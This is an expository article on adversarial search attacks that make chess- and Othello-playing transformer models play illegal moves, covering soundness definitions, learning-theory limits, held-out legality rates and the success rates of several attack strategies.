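# Adversarial attacks on the rule-following of sequence models trained on board games

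## Game-playing sequence models and what counts as an attack

A game-playing sequence model is a neural network that predicts the next move of a board game from the moves played so far. It has the same design as the language models behind chatbots, usually a small transformer (a network that takes in a string of symbols and outputs a probability for each symbol that could come next), but it is trained only on game records, usually of chess or Othello. It receives no board, list of pieces or statement of the rules, yet such models play legal moves almost all the time. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. On games outside the training set, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation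 in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) reported that a chess model trained on 16 million human games made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

There are two possible explanations for such figures. Training may have produced a network that tracks where the pieces stand and applies the rules to them, which researchers call an implicit world model. Or it may have produced a network that relies on many regularities, which yield legal moves in familiar games but fail elsewhere. Ordinary games do little to distinguish the two, because either network would play them legally. In an adversarial attack, a procedure called the adversary searches for games where the two would behave differently, choosing the model's input to provoke an illegal move. The main study of this kind is Balogh and Jelasity's *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), which deals with chess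 and is the source of most of the definitions below.

### From board to tokens

A transformer works on tokens, symbols from a fixed vocabulary, so training one on a game requires choosing symbols for that game. This is easy in Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Four discs fill the centre at the start, which leaves 60 playable squares, and Li and colleagues used one token for each. A4 is token 4 and H6 is token 58. The input does not indicate that C4 and B4 are neighbours.

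In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) used Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation, which names a move's origin and destination squares, as in e2e4. They split each move into two tokens, e2 and e4. Their 77-token vocabulary consisted of the 64 squares, some letters for pieces, and markers for the start of a game, its end and padding. Balogh and Jelasity adopted this scheme, so their moves have two tokens each, or three when a pawn reaches the last rank and a letter shows what it becomes. UCI has no sign for a capture or a check, but *ChessQA* (2025) points out that its moves can be read without the board, whereas in the notation human players use, the same knight move might be Nf3 or Ngf3, depending on where other pieces stand. Karvonen used human notation and made each character a token, for a vocabulary of 32.

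The network first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in the Othello model. These vectors are random before training. They pass through a stack of layers (eight in that model), where each position in the sequence can use information from earlier positions but not later ones. The network then uses the final vector to score every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the move that was actually played, which is called the next-token objective.

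When each chess move is split into a starting square and an ending square, a tester can supply the first and see how the model completes the move. Toshniwal and colleagues give the history e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 and then the single token f1, where White has a bishop. The legal completions are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. Answering g1 would suggest that the model has lost track of which piece is on f1, because bishops do not move sideways, while answering g2 would suggest that it has lost track of White's own pawn there.

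Splitting a move into a start square and a destination also means that a model that picks the most likely token at each step may not produce the most likely move. The probability of a move is the probability of its start square times the probability of its destination given that start. Suppose the model gives f1 a probability of 0.4, spread evenly over the bishop's five destinations, and gives another start square 0.3, with nearly all of it on one destination. Picking token by token then produces a bishop move with a probability of 0.08, even though another move has a probability of nearly 0.3.

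### Soundness

Let s = a₁…aₖ be a history of moves and W(s) the set of moves that the rules allow next. The history is valid if every move in it was legal when played, that is, if each aᵢ belongs to W(a₁…aᵢ₋₁). The empty history counts as valid. Let M(a|s) be the probability that the model gives to move a after s, and m(s) the move it plays. Under greedy decoding, m(s) is the continuation with the highest probability, chosen token by token where moves have several tokens. Balogh and Jelasity call the model sound if

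m(s) ∈ W(s) for every valid s with W(s) ≠ ∅.

The last condition sets aside histories that end in checkmate or stalemate, where no legal reply exists.

Games suit the question because W is a computer program. For chess, free software such as python-chess computes the set of acceptable continuations exactly, for any history and without human judges, whereas nobody can write down that set for most of what language models do. This is possible because, as *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) states, a legal list of moves leads to exactly one position. The position includes information that isn't visible on the board but can be determined from the move list, such as whether a king may still castle, which depends on whether it has moved before.

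For example, suppose the opening moves e2e4 f7f6 are given and the adversary, playing White, continues with d1h5. All three moves are legal. The queen now checks the black king on e8 along the diagonal opened by Black's pawn move. The king has no safe square and no black piece can take the queen, so Black must block the diagonal, and the only move in W(s) that does so is g7g6. If the model outputs b8c6, it has chosen one of the most common developing moves in chess, and the knight on b8 can reach c6, but the move is illegal because it leaves the king in check. That one reply would be enough to show that the model is unsound.

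An adversary's failure to find an attack does not prove that a model is sound, because soundness is a claim about every valid history. Chess has 400 valid histories two moves long, 197,281 four moves long, and far too many to check at the length of a real game. Where one search finds no attack, a better search might still find one.

Soundness is also a modest requirement, because it concerns only the move the model plays. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard called recovery, which requires the model to give positive probability to all the legal continuations of every valid history and to no others. A model that knew only one legal reply to each position would be sound but would fall far short of recovery. In practice, trained networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so the tester has to choose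 a threshold below which a probability counts as zero, and the verdict can depend on that choice. These tiny probabilities are also why the definition of soundness has to include the decoding rule. If moves were drawn at random from the full distribution, any such model would eventually play an illegal one, so none could be sound.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked games in which the model breaks the rules at some point. It is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict for comparing models that all fail. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, the adversary plays White and the model plays Black. Under greedy decoding, the model always gives the same reply to the same history, so a non-random adversary would produce the same game every time. To vary the games, they began each one with a different warm-up sequence, using the first 10 moves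 of 1,000 training games. They also counted it as a violation if the model output the end-of-game marker before the game was over.

This rate is measured per game, whereas the legality figures quoted earlier are per move, so the same behaviour can produce very different numbers. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had an Othello model generate 1,000 games by sampling moves from its own probabilities, and 885 were legal throughout. If the errors fell evenly over the 58 moves the model generated in each game, only about 0.2% of moves would be illegal, yet more than one game in nine contained an illegal move with no adversary present. An attack success rate therefore means little without a baseline, and it rises with the length of the game.

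### Illegal moves and bad moves

The goal of an attack on rule-following is to make the model play an illegal move. Black's f7f6 in the example is weak but legal, so it doesn't count as a successful attack.

Measurements on language models that play chess suggest that the legality and strength of their moves can change quite independently. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), successive stages of training raised a model's share of legal moves from 38% to 61%, while the share of its moves that matched the chess engine Stockfish's first choice stayed at 9–10%. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) measures legality and strength separately, recording the share of legal moves and then ranking only those moves from worst to best.

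*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) shows most clearly that a model can keep almost all of its ability to pick good legal moves without reliably distinguishing legal moves from illegal ones. The experiment left replies to a check out of the prediction targets during training. In positions with the king in check, the resulting model put 0.48 of its probability on moves that ignored the check, the same fault as b8c6 above. Among the legal replies, its top choice was the move actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a model with normal training and 30% expected by chance.

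Training data can blur this distinction. Strong players make no illegal moves and few terrible ones, and Balogh and Jelasity note that a model trained to predict moves from their games cannot tell the two kinds of move apart. It may avoid an illegal move for the same reason it avoids losing its queen, without having learned the rule.

### Which inputs test the rules

Testers can depart from familiar games in several ways, and an illegal reply does not mean the same thing in each.

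The adversary can use valid game histories made unusual by moves that no sensible player would choose. The model has still seen every token many times in training, and the rules still determine exactly which replies are legal. An illegal reply is therefore the most direct evidence available that the model has not learned the rules. This test is fair even for a model trained on good games, because the rules of chess apply to silly games too, though it may be an unfair way to judge the model's usefulness in normal play. An illegal reply does not always reveal its cause. A model that tries to move a piece from an empty square has evidently lost track of the position, but many other errors could come from either tracking the position incorrectly or learning a wrong rule.

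A tester can also present the same valid game in different notation. For example, the UCI moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 become 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 in the notation human players use (*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, 2026). An illegal reply may then show only that the model cannot read the input. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models made fewer illegal moves in human notation than in UCI, and *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found that training such models on chess worked far worse in UCI. Both papers suggest that the models had seen more human notation. The rules are the same in both notations, so they alone cannot explain the gap. Exposure to the unfamiliar notation seems to close it, at least for small models. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained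 a network on ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled square names, and it predicted the legal moves of both almost perfectly.

Finally, the history itself may contain an illegal move. Cao and colleagues built such inputs by replacing one move of a legal Othello game with an illegal one and leaving the rest unchanged, so the later moves were played from a position that the altered history does not produce. These inputs are useful for detecting the violation from the model's internal activity, which was their purpose. They cannot show that a reply breaks the rules, because the rules do not cover play after an illegal move. Chawla and colleagues make this explicit by formally defining the set of legal moves after an illegal history as empty. A tester could adopt a convention, such as ignoring the illegal move, but would then be measuring agreement with a convention that the model never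 had a chance to learn.

### What the attacker can see

Security researchers classify attackers by what they know as well as what they want, as NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, does in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Three levels of access matter for game-playing models. An attacker who sees only the model's moves (black-box access) can try different histories and look for an illegal reply. One who also sees the output probabilities can compare legal moves even when none of them draws an illegal reply yet. A move after which the model gives an illegal reply a probability of 0.3 is more promising than one after which it gives 0.001. An attacker who has the weights (white-box access) can read the network's internal activations and calculate how small changes in the input would alter the output. The adversaries of Balogh and Jelasity cover much of this range: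 one plays random legal moves, others use the model's probabilities, and one uses a board-state probe, a small classifier that predicts the position of the pieces from the activations. All of them also need a program for W to keep their own moves legal.

More access to the model makes a counterexample easier to find, but the counterexample is just as valid provided that the attack produces an ordinary list of legal moves, which anyone can replay against the same model without special access.

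## What learning theory and ordinary accuracy tests can establish

Game records contain only legal moves, so a network trained on them has to infer what the rules forbid from the moves that never appear. Learning theorists have studied this problem, called learning from positive examples, since the 1960s. Their results help us judge how much we can reasonably expect of a game-playing sequence model, but not whether any particular model has learned the rules.

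### Why legal games alone do not determine the rules

In this theory a language is any set of strings, so the set of all valid chess histories is a language. E. Mark Gold, in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), imagined an adversary that controls the learner's training examples rather than attacking a finished model. The adversary picks a target language K from a list of candidates L₁, L₂, L₃, … and shows the learner the strings of K one at a time. It can show them in any order and repeat them, but every string of K must appear eventually. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is K and gets no feedback on the guess. The learner identifies K in the limit if, from some finite step onward, all its guesses are correct.

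Gold proved that no learner can do this for every language in some simple families, such as the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a proof that uses sets of integers instead of strings. In a simplified version, the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each n = 0, 1, 2, …, the set of integers from −n upwards. The adversary begins with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "0 and upwards", because the adversary could continue this way forever, and then that guess would be right. When the learner makes that guess, the adversary shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and upwards", then shows −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so K is the set of all integers, but the learner has guessed a smaller set infinitely many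 times.

A learner could avoid this trap by guessing "all integers" from the start, but then it would be wrong forever if K were one of the smaller sets, because positive examples never contradict a guess that is too large.

Balogh and Jelasity cite Gold's theorem as a reason to test only for soundness, not for knowledge of every legal move. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to their models, because Othello games last at most 60 moves and their chess training games at most 150, which makes the number of valid histories finite. A learner could therefore guess that the valid games are exactly those it has seen so far, and it would be right once it had seen them all. There are far too many games for this to be practical, so the theorem is still a useful warning. The theorem rules out a method that succeeds for every candidate set of rules in a family, but a network that happens to favour the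 right kind of rules may still learn chess without any guarantee.

### Why producing valid strings is easier

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's setting but asked the learner to output a string from K that has not yet appeared, rather than to name K. If Sₜ is the set of strings shown by step t, the learner generates from K in the limit if, after some step t*, every output lies in K but not in Sₜ. They proved that one algorithm achieves this for every countable list of infinite languages. (If K were finite, the learner would run out of new strings.) The integer example is easy because the largest number shown so far plus one belongs to every candidate that fits the examples, so the learner can output it without finding out which candidate is K.

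The general case is harder. Generating from the first language on the list that contains all the examples so far fails if a language before K contains all of K and more, since no example will ever rule that language out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead use what they call critical languages. A language is critical if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains them. Each critical language therefore contains all the later ones. K eventually becomes critical and stays critical, because any earlier language that doesn't contain K lacks some string of K, and that string must eventually appear among the examples. At step t, the algorithm takes the first t languages and generates from the last critical one. Once K is critical and among those t languages, the last critical language is K or a subset of K, so the output is valid.

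However, the algorithm may draw its strings from an ever narrower part of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every method must narrow in this way. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examine the trade-off between validity and breadth. More recent work includes *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026).

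A model whose opponent chooses half of the moves cannot retreat to a narrow, safe part of the language. Its task is closer to what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call prompted generation, in which the adversary also supplies the beginning of a string at each step and the learner must complete it. They show that success in the limit is still possible, under stronger assumptions about the prompts or about the learner's computing power. But no number of examples fixed in advance is enough, even with only two candidate languages. Suppose both candidates contain every string that starts with a. Of the strings that start with b, one candidate contains those of odd length and the other those of even length. The adversary can show as many strings starting with a as it likes and then ask for a completion of b, and the learner cannot determine from those examples whether the completed string should have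 odd or even length. Without prompts, some sample size suffices for any given finite list of candidates, and in this example the learner could keep producing strings that start with a.

I think of expert chess games as resembling the strings that start with a.

An adversary that steers the game into positions no expert would reach is then asking for a completion of b. Expert games also break the theorem's assumption that every string of K eventually appears, because experts never play some of the legal games with very bad moves. Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that some step t* exists, and the learner cannot tell when it has passed t*. The theorem's algorithm works through an explicit list of candidates, whereas training a transformer adjusts a fixed number of weights on a finite set of games. So the theorem shows that soundness is not a hopeless goal, but it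 gives no reason to believe any trained network has reached it.

### Legality on held-out games

Before 2025, researchers mostly judged these models by how often they predicted legal moves in games kept out of the training data. The tester stops a game after each move, has the model predict the next one, and checks whether its top prediction is legal. The game then continues with the move actually played, so an illegal prediction does not affect later ones.

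Li and colleagues' Othello network had an error rate of 0.01% when trained on random games and 5.17% when trained on championship games. To test whether the model trained on random games had memorised them, they trained another on a "skewed" set of 20 million random games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and they removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. The new model's error rate was still only 0.02%. Even if the test games covered all four openings and every error fell in games that began with C5, the error rate in those games would be only about 0.08%.

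This is good evidence against memorisation of whole games. It is weaker evidence that the model had learned the rules, because the test games were random like the training games and, as Li and colleagues point out, different openings can lead to the same position. A network that relied on many partial regularities might well apply them to the missing quarter. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) later extended the experiment by training seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and concluded that they too learned to play.

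In chess, Toshniwal and colleagues gave their model an easier test. They supplied the starting square and checked only the destination, in 1,000 positions between 51 and 100 moves into a game. After training on 200,000 games, the model chose a legal destination 97.7% of the time for the piece that the human player had actually moved, and 91.9% of the time for other movable pieces. Asking about a piece the player had not moved therefore raised the error rate from 2.3% to 8.1%, even though the game histories were the same.

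Balogh and Jelasity measured the legality of whole moves, which ranged from 94.65% to 99.98% across their 24 chess models on 10,000 held-out games. The table gives error rates for the models trained with the next-token objective, alongside the Othello results.

| Study | Training games | Illegal first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 20 million random Othello games | 0.01% |
| Li and colleagues | 20 million random Othello games, none opening with C5 | 0.02% |
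| Li and colleagues | about 112,000 championship Othello games | 5.17% |
| Balogh and Jelasity | 500,000 random chess games | 3.66% |
| Balogh and Jelasity | 500,000 high-quality chess games | 3.60% |
| Balogh and Jelasity | 2 million random chess games | 0.86% |
| Balogh and Jelasity | 10 million random chess games | 0.14% |
| Balogh and Jelasity | 8 million chess games between engines | 0.23% |
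| Balogh and Jelasity | 16 million human chess games | 0.15% |

More training games clearly help. But the test games for each chess model were of the same kind as its training games, so the figures only measure how it performs on games of that kind.

### How a wrong model can score almost perfectly

A model that allowed every legal continuation and no others would meet the recovery standard of Vafa and colleagues. They show that a model can score nearly perfectly without coming close to that standard.

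Their example is a variant of Connect Four. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and n rows, and play continues until the grid is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A model that has no information about the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 will therefore suggest only legal moves as long as no column is full. With n = 1,000, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of board states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%. This model would get a nearly perfect score on a test that used randomly chosen states.

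An adversary would expose the model's flaw in every game. Suppose the model breaks ties by always playing column 1. If the adversary plays there too, the column is full after 1,000 moves, and the model's next move is illegal.

This artificial example illustrates a general weakness. Two positions can allow exactly the same moves now but different moves later, so a model can confuse them and still choose a legal next move. In chess, a king that has moved and returned to its original square looks the same as one that never moved, but it may no longer castle. If other pieces still stand between the king and rook, castling is illegal either way, so a test of the next move cannot detect the confusion. Vafa and colleagues found a practical example in models trained on taxi routes, which gave almost all valid directions but performed badly when forced to take detours.

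### From single moves to whole games

Small error rates also add up over a game. Balogh and Jelasity's next-token model, trained on 16 million human games that last 70 moves on average, predicted a legal move 99.85% of the time. If errors were independent and equally likely at every move, the probability of 70 moves without an error would be 0.9985⁷⁰ ≈ 0.90, so about one game in ten would contain an illegal move.

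Errors are probably not independent, since a model that tracks a bishop's position incorrectly may keep making errors for several moves. But this dependence can hardly increase the share of held-out games that contain an error. An error rate of 0.15% over 70 moves gives an average of 0.105 errors per game, so at most 10.5% of the games can contain one, and clustering would lower that share. The share could exceed 10.5% only on different games.

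They change even when the model plays against itself. Starting from the opening moves of training games, the same model broke the rules in 42.7% of the games it completed alone. If errors were independent and occurred at the old rate, games would have to last about 370 moves to produce that figure. Part of the excess probably comes from imitating human games. In the training data, 70% of these stop before the rules require it, for instance when a player resigns, and a premature ending counts as a violation. The model trained on 10 million random games allows a fairer comparison because all of those games ended according to the rules. Its legality of 99.86% would imply a violation in about 13% of games of average length, but it broke the rules in 26.3% of the games it played alone.

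Held-out legality can even rank models in the wrong order. The model with the best score, 99.98%, had learned from the same human games but with the legal-distribution objective, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all legal continuations. When it played alone, it broke the rules in 91.6% of games, probably because such models become very unreliable once a game exceeds the 150-move limit of the training data. The held-out games had the same limit, so they could not reveal this failure.

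An adversary also gains by comparing many histories before choosing one. If it has 30 legal moves on each turn and checks the model's reply to each, it examines 900 replies over 30 turns. Even if errors were scattered at random at a rate of 0.15%, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.9985⁹⁰⁰, or about 74%. If errors are more common in unusual positions, an adversary that seeks them out should do better still.

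### A lost position or an unlearned rule

Readers of Li and colleagues' paper disagreed about how to interpret an individual error. In *Large language models learn to represent the world* (2023), a summary of the paper, a forum user called gjm suggested that the network trained on championship games made more errors because it was too small to learn both the rules and good strategy. In the comments, another user, Vaniver, suggested instead that several sets of rules might be compatible with expert play, so the games did not show the network which set was right.

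gjm agreed that this was literally true. No number of expert games can exclude the possibility that the rules are those of Othello except that one particular stupid move is illegal in one particular position. But someone who believed in such an extra prohibition would still play only legal moves, whereas the network's first choice was illegal about 5% of the time. gjm came to prefer a simpler explanation, that the random dataset was far larger, and regretted that Li and colleagues had not trained a model on random and championship datasets of equal size. Balogh and Jelasity's results provide that comparison for chess. With 500,000 games each, the error rates were 3.66% for random games and 3.60% for high-quality ones, which supports gjm's view, at least for tests on familiar kinds of games.

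Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020) describes Gwern Branwen's earlier attempt to teach chess to the language model GPT-2. Gwern argued that a network can play an illegal move even if it has learned the rules. It receives only the list of moves, so it has to reconstruct the board each time, which Gwern compared to "blindfold blitz chess". If it gets the board wrong, it can apply the rules correctly and still play an illegal move. Gwern took an error rate as low as 0.01% as a sign that the network had learned the rules very well, and predicted that the rate would fall much closer to zero if the network received the full position. gjm replied that this would have defeated the purpose of the experiment, which was to find out whether a network that receives only moves develops a representation of the board.

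An illegal move counts against soundness whether the model has the rule wrong or the board position wrong, but the difference matters for what we conclude about the network. A model that has learned how bishops move but sometimes tracks their positions incorrectly has learned more than one that hasn't learned how they move, and counting illegal moves does not distinguish the two.

Gwern was less optimistic about rare rules. In chess, a pawn that reaches the last rank must become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and players nearly always choose a queen. Gwern guessed that one would have to watch well over 1,000 grandmaster games to see all four options and be confident that a pawn cannot become a king or a piece of the opposite colour, or remain a pawn. Learning such details from fewer games would require prior knowledge, perhaps from other board games or written descriptions of the rules,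 or the chance to try a move and discover that it is illegal. gjm thought that people would correctly infer the much simpler rules of Othello from a fairly small number of games, but accepted that a network might not.

A model can be sound without knowing every rare option. A model that always promotes to a queen never makes an illegal promotion, because any pawn that can promote can become a queen. But a model that doesn't know a rare move will break the rules when that move is the only legal one. For example, a pawn that advances two squares can give check so that the only escape is to capture it en passant, a special capture available to an enemy pawn only on the next move. A model that has not learned this capture can avoid it in most games without breaking any rule, but in that position every other move is illegal.

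## Search attacks on chess models

Positions that lead the model to make an illegal move are rare in held-out games, so finding one by testing on those games may take a long time. Balogh and Jelasity instead had a program play against the model and steer each game towards positions where an illegal reply seemed likely. Most of the program's moves draw a legal reply, so it has to estimate which of about 30 possible moves brings the model closest to an error. The five adversaries in the study differ only in how they make that estimate.

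### The attack procedure

After the ten-move warm-up sequence, the adversary (White) and the model (Black) take turns as follows.

1. A chess program lists W(s), the set of legal moves after the history s.
2. For every move a in W(s), the adversary computes a score f(M, sa), where M is the model under attack and sa is the history with a added at the end.
3. The adversary plays the move with the highest score.
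4. The model replies with m(sa), its greedy choice.
5. The chess program checks the reply. If the reply is illegal, the attack has succeeded. If it is legal, both moves join the history and the next turn begins.

In symbols, the adversary's move is

a* = argmax f(M, sa), taken over all a ∈ W(s).

The attack fails if the game ends under the rules before the model makes an error. The adversary never takes back a move, so each game explores only one of an enormous number of possible lines of play.

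The score only ranks moves that are already legal, so a poor f finds fewer counterexamples but never a false one.

### How the five adversaries score a move

The Illegal Move Oracle looks at how the model would respond. For each legal move a, it finds the illegal reply to which the model gives the highest probability, and uses that probability as the score:

f(M, sa) = max M(b|sa), taken over all b ∉ W(sa).

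The Board State Oracle uses a board-state probe that reads the network's last layer and predicts what is on each of the 64 squares from 13 options (six types of piece for each side, or empty). Each move is scored by the probe's loss, which is higher when the probe gives less probability to the true contents of the squares. The adversary picks the move with the highest loss. Balogh and Jelasity reasoned that if the network uses this representation of the board to choose its moves, corrupting it should also disrupt those choices.

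Adversarial Detours, an idea from Vafa and colleagues, scores each of White's moves by −M(a|s), regardless of the reply. The adversary therefore always plays the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, in the hope of reaching positions unlike any in the training games.

The other two adversaries are baselines. One plays a random legal move, and the other plays the legal move to which the model gives the highest probability, with f(M, sa) = M(a|s). In the second case, the model in effect chooses the moves for both sides, except that White never plays an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity call this adversary a "benevolent oracle" because it keeps the game close to what the model predicts.

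### A worked position

Suppose White has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the model gives the probabilities below. The numbers are invented. Suppose also, for now, that each move is a single token, so the model's greedy reply is the one with the highest probability.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for White's move | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probe's loss after the move | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
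| Most likely legal reply | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Most likely illegal reply | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| All illegal replies together | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The Illegal Move Oracle compares the probabilities of an illegal reply to A, B and C, which are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.15, and plays B. The model's most probable reply to B is the illegal move, at 0.40 against 0.35 for the next most probable, so the attack succeeds immediately. The Board State Oracle plays C because the probe's loss is greatest there, and Adversarial Detours plays C because the model gives it the lowest probability. The model replies to C with a legal move and the game continues. The baseline that plays the model's most probable move chooses A and also gets a legal reply. A random mover has a one in three chance of playing B.

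A variant of the Illegal Move Oracle adds up the probabilities of all the illegal replies instead of taking the largest. It would choose C, where four illegal replies at 0.15 each total 0.60. Under greedy decoding, the model would answer C with the legal reply at 0.30, so the variant would miss the immediate success that B offers. If the model drew its reply at random from its probabilities, C would be the better choice, with a 60% chance of an illegal reply against 45% for B.

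The original Illegal Move Oracle can miss an immediate success too. Suppose the most likely legal reply to B had a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.35, and the legal replies to C had probabilities of 0.12, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.08. The model would then answer B with a legal move and C with an illegal one, because the most likely reply to C is an illegal move with a probability of 0.15. The adversary would still play B, where the most likely illegal reply has a probability of 0.40. Its score measures how probable an illegal reply is, but the model plays that reply only if no legal one is more probable. Checking the model's reply to every legal move first would be a simple way to close this gap, but Balogh and Jelasity's formula doesn't include this step.

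A similar gap arises because real chess moves have two or three tokens. The adversary compares the probabilities of whole moves, but a model that decodes token by token may not play its most probable move, as in the earlier example of the bishop on f1.

### Success rates

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models with the GPT-2 architecture, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. They trained one model for each combination of six datasets and four training methods. The methods used either the next-token objective or the legal-distribution objective, with or without a board-state probe trained alongside the model. Every adversary played every model from 1,000 warm-up sequences, for a total of 120,000 games. None of the models was sound, and against most of them at least one adversary succeeded in nearly every game.

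The table compares two of the models trained with the next-token objective. Random-10M was trained on 10 million random games, and Lichess-16M on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The three approximate figures are calculated from differences that Balogh and Jelasity report in a later experiment.

| Adversary | Random-10M | Lichess-16M |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal Move Oracle | 97.2% | about 39% |
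| Board State Oracle | 54.1% | about 6% |
| Adversarial Detours | 51.6% | about 7% |
| Random moves | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| Model's preferred moves | 17.2% | 28.7% |

With 1,000 games per figure, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, so most of these gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

The Illegal Move Oracle has the highest success rate in both columns. Oddly, the other two purpose-built attacks do worse than random moves against both models. The Board State Oracle has the most access of the five attacks because it reads the network's activations, but it gains little from this. The network's choice of move seems to depend only weakly on what the probe reads. Adversarial Detours uses moves to which the model assigns very low probability. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that, for the model, these are much the same as random moves, and they describe the two success rates as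 similar. The rates are similar for many of their models, but against Random-10M, Adversarial Detours trails random moves by almost 16 percentage points.

The two baselines are closer for a model trained on 8 million games between chess engines (Stockfish-8M). Random moves succeed in 14.9% of games and the model's top-ranked moves in 19.0%.

Success per game also depends on how long the adversary prolongs the game. Against Random-10M, games with random moves lasted an average of 106.5 moves after the warm-up, while the Board State Oracle's lasted 43.9. Half of those moves are the model's replies, so the Board State Oracle caused about one violation per 41 replies, compared with one per 79 for random moves and one per 26 for the Illegal Move Oracle. By this measure, the Board State Oracle is a better attack than random play, although it succeeds in fewer games. Nearly half its games ended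 without a violation, presumably by an early checkmate or draw. The comparison is rough because errors are not equally likely at every stage of a game, but it suggests a weakness in all five scores, none of which rewards prolonging the game.

The same effect probably helps explain why random moves do so badly against Lichess-16M. A model trained on human games is likely to checkmate a random player quickly. Games against random moves lasted 50.4 moves on average, compared with 84.8 when White followed the model's predictions, and the longer games gave the model many more chances to make an illegal move.

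To check whether the results held beyond GPT-2, Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 models of the same size using Meta's later LLaMA architecture. The Illegal Move Oracle succeeded against the next-token versions in 97.9% of games for Random-10M, 83.8% for Stockfish-8M and 65.9% for Lichess-16M. Against the Lichess-16M model, random moves succeeded in 22.9% of games and the model's preferred moves in 28.0%. The apparent resistance of the GPT-2 model trained on Lichess games is therefore partly due to its architecture, since a LLaMA model trained with the same data and objective failed in about two games out of three.

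### When the model samples its moves

In the attacks described so far, the model always played its top choice. Language models in use often sample instead, so Balogh and Jelasity repeated the attacks with two common sampling rules. Under top-k sampling with k = 4, the model keeps the four most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws one at random. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, it keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Each figure averages three runs from the same warm-up sequences.

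The results with top-k sampling, again for models trained with the next-token objective, were as follows.

| Adversary | Random-10M | Stockfish-8M | Lichess-16M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal Move Oracle | 95.8% | 78.7% | 65.4% |
| Board State Oracle | 70.6% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Random moves | 70.3% | 32.6% | 24.6% |
| Model's preferred moves | 31.5% | 26.3% | 62.3% |

Almost every rate is higher than under greedy decoding. The rate is slightly lower only for some models trained on random games, which the Illegal Move Oracle already defeated nearly every time with greedy decoding.

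Part of the increase comes from the sampling rule. Suppose Black is in check and only the king can move. There is one legal starting square, but top-k sampling with k = 4 also keeps three wrong tokens. However well the network has learned the rules, it has some chance of breaking them here, and these chances add up over a long game. Top-p sampling avoids this problem when the model gives the right square a probability of at least 0.9, because it then keeps nothing else. When the model spreads its probability widely, however, top-p sampling can make errors more likely, since it keeps many more than four tokens. Against Random-10M, random moves succeeded in 80.4% of games under top-p sampling, ten percentage points more than under top-k.

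Against Random-10M, the success rate of Adversarial Detours rises from 51.6% under greedy decoding to 94.4% under top-k and 97.3% under top-p, while random moves gain only a few points under top-k. Sampling brings the detours almost level with the Illegal Move Oracle, which reaches 97.8% under top-p, and puts them 0.3 points ahead against the version of the model trained with a joint probe. These results make it hard to accept Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion that the relative strength of the attacks stays about the same across decoding methods. One possible explanation for the rise is that a surprising move leaves the model with a legal first choice but considerable probability on illegal alternatives, as move C did in the worked position, so sampling can select an illegal move where greedy decoding would not.

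The Illegal Move Oracle assumes that the model plays its top choice, yet it still works well when the model samples. Balogh and Jelasity infer that it steers games into whole regions where the model's knowledge is patchy, rather than just finding isolated errors. The results for random games fit this inference. The Lichess model provides weaker support, because its failure rate also rose by 34 points when White played the model's preferred moves. That left the rate only three points below the one for the Illegal Move Oracle. Many of those failures are games that the model ends too early, so the positions need not be unusual.

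### Adding up the illegal probabilities

Balogh and Jelasity tested the summed variant, which maximises the total probability of an illegal reply, as an attack tailored to sampling. Their implementation considers only replies that top-k sampling could reach. In the experiments, the summed variant mostly worked better against greedy play, while maximising the single largest illegal probability mostly worked better against sampling, the opposite of what one might expect.

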